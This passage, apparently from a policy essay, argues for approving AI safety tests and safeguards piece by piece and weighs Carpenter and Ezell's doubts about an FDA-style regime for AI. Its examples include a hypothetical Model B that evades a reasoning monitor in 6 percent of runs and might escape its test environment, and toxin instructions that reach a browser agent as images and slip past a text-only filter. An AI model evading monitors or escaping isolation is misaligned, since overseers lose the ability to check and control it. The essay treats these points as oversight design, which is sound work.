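| Biology test, for scores up to 85 percent | It scores 61 percent, and Model A scored 60 | Holds |
| Identity checks on customers | Nothing relevant | Holds |
| Misuse filter that reads text | The browser agent also works from images | Holds for chat and coding only |
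| Monitor that reads reasoning, if a model evades it in no more than 3 percent of runs | It evades the monitor in 6 percent of runs | Lapses |
| Isolated test environment, up to Model A's hacking ability | It finds software flaws that Model A missed | Lapses |

The reviewers have to start with the last row, because they can't safely measure Model B's hacking ability in an environment it might escape. The developer therefore builds stricter isolation, and someone checks it before the cyber tests begin.

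For biology, the developer cites the approved test to support the claim that the test's tasks are reasonable stand-ins for the difficult steps. The developer still has to show that testers got Model B's best performance and that 61 percent is below the level of concern. Reviewers also reexamine the ways harm could occur, because an agent with a browser might be able to order laboratory supplies, and the test's approval doesn't cover that possibility.

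Model A's safety case relied on the model lacking the ability to do serious harm with its cyber skills. Model B is too capable for the developer to reuse that argument with new numbers. The developer has to argue instead that control measures would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) classes this as a separate kind of argument. Reviewers therefore examine the safeguards and a replacement monitor in full. They also examine Model B's behavior and the browser agent in full, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

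### Checking the approved parts together

Reviewers would still have to check whether the separately approved parts work together. They could begin by tracing requests through each product. In Model B's browser agent, instructions for making a toxin could appear in an image on a web page and reach the model without passing through the text filter. The developer could release the chat and coding products but hold back the agent until it had a filter that read images.

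Reviewers should also compare the assumptions behind the approvals. Suppose the filter sends 60 alerts an hour to the company's safety staff, and the new monitor sends 50. Each approval assumes that staff will read every alert within the hour. The team can read 80 an hour, so each assumption is true when only one system is running, but when both are running, 30 alerts an hour go unread. Reviewers could find the problem by listing every person, computer and network that more than one safeguard depends on.

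Finally, testers should attack the complete product, with all its safeguards running, and look for attacks that no single approval covered. Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group already reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, uses them to assess the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on deployment, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An outside regulator would need the same two reports and permission to run its own tests on the complete product.

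### Does AI break the assumptions behind approval?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that any such system would work. It studies approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests before a product is released and can block its release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation in medicine depends on several favorable conditions. A drug is an identifiable molecule made by an identifiable company. Regulators can see that testing is taking place, and they know most of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage. Trials have enough patients for regulators to estimate how often these harms occur.

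Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well. Other companies can retrain a model or build it into new software, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product. If one version causes harm, a regulator may not know whether the finding applies to the others. Some possible harms have never happened, and nobody can assign them a probability. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

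Their objection about identifying the product applies to reviewing only what is new, because a reviewer must decide what to compare before looking for differences. It helps if the developer declares the tools, safeguards and use along with the model, since the approval then covers a particular product instead of everything built on the same weights. This doesn't help when anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't declare what strangers will do to the model. An approval that depends on filters or monitoring therefore shouldn't apply to such a model.

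The best reply to the rest is that approving a method requires much less knowledge than approving a model. A regulator can find that a biology test measures what its developer claims without knowing the probability of every catastrophe. If several developers use the same approved test, the regulator also starts to collect comparable results, which Carpenter and Ezell say AI lacks. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs, and the rules developed over decades along with pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect lighter AI rules and better tests to provide lessons for stronger regulation, and they deny having shown that approval is impossible.

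That reply doesn't answer their point about unimagined dangers. A list of approved tests could make the problem worse if developers and reviewers stopped looking for anything else. Each review should therefore reserve some time, perhaps a fifth, for open-ended testing by people who didn't write the approved methods. The EU code already requires developers to include open-ended testing in their own evaluations.

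Carpenter and Ezell also warn about relying on work that companies promise to do later. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI approval that depends on later monitoring should lapse automatically if the results don't arrive on time. Even then, as they point out, a regulator can't count on learning gradually from the worst harms of AI, because they might be impossible to recover from, a problem that drug regulation seldom faced.
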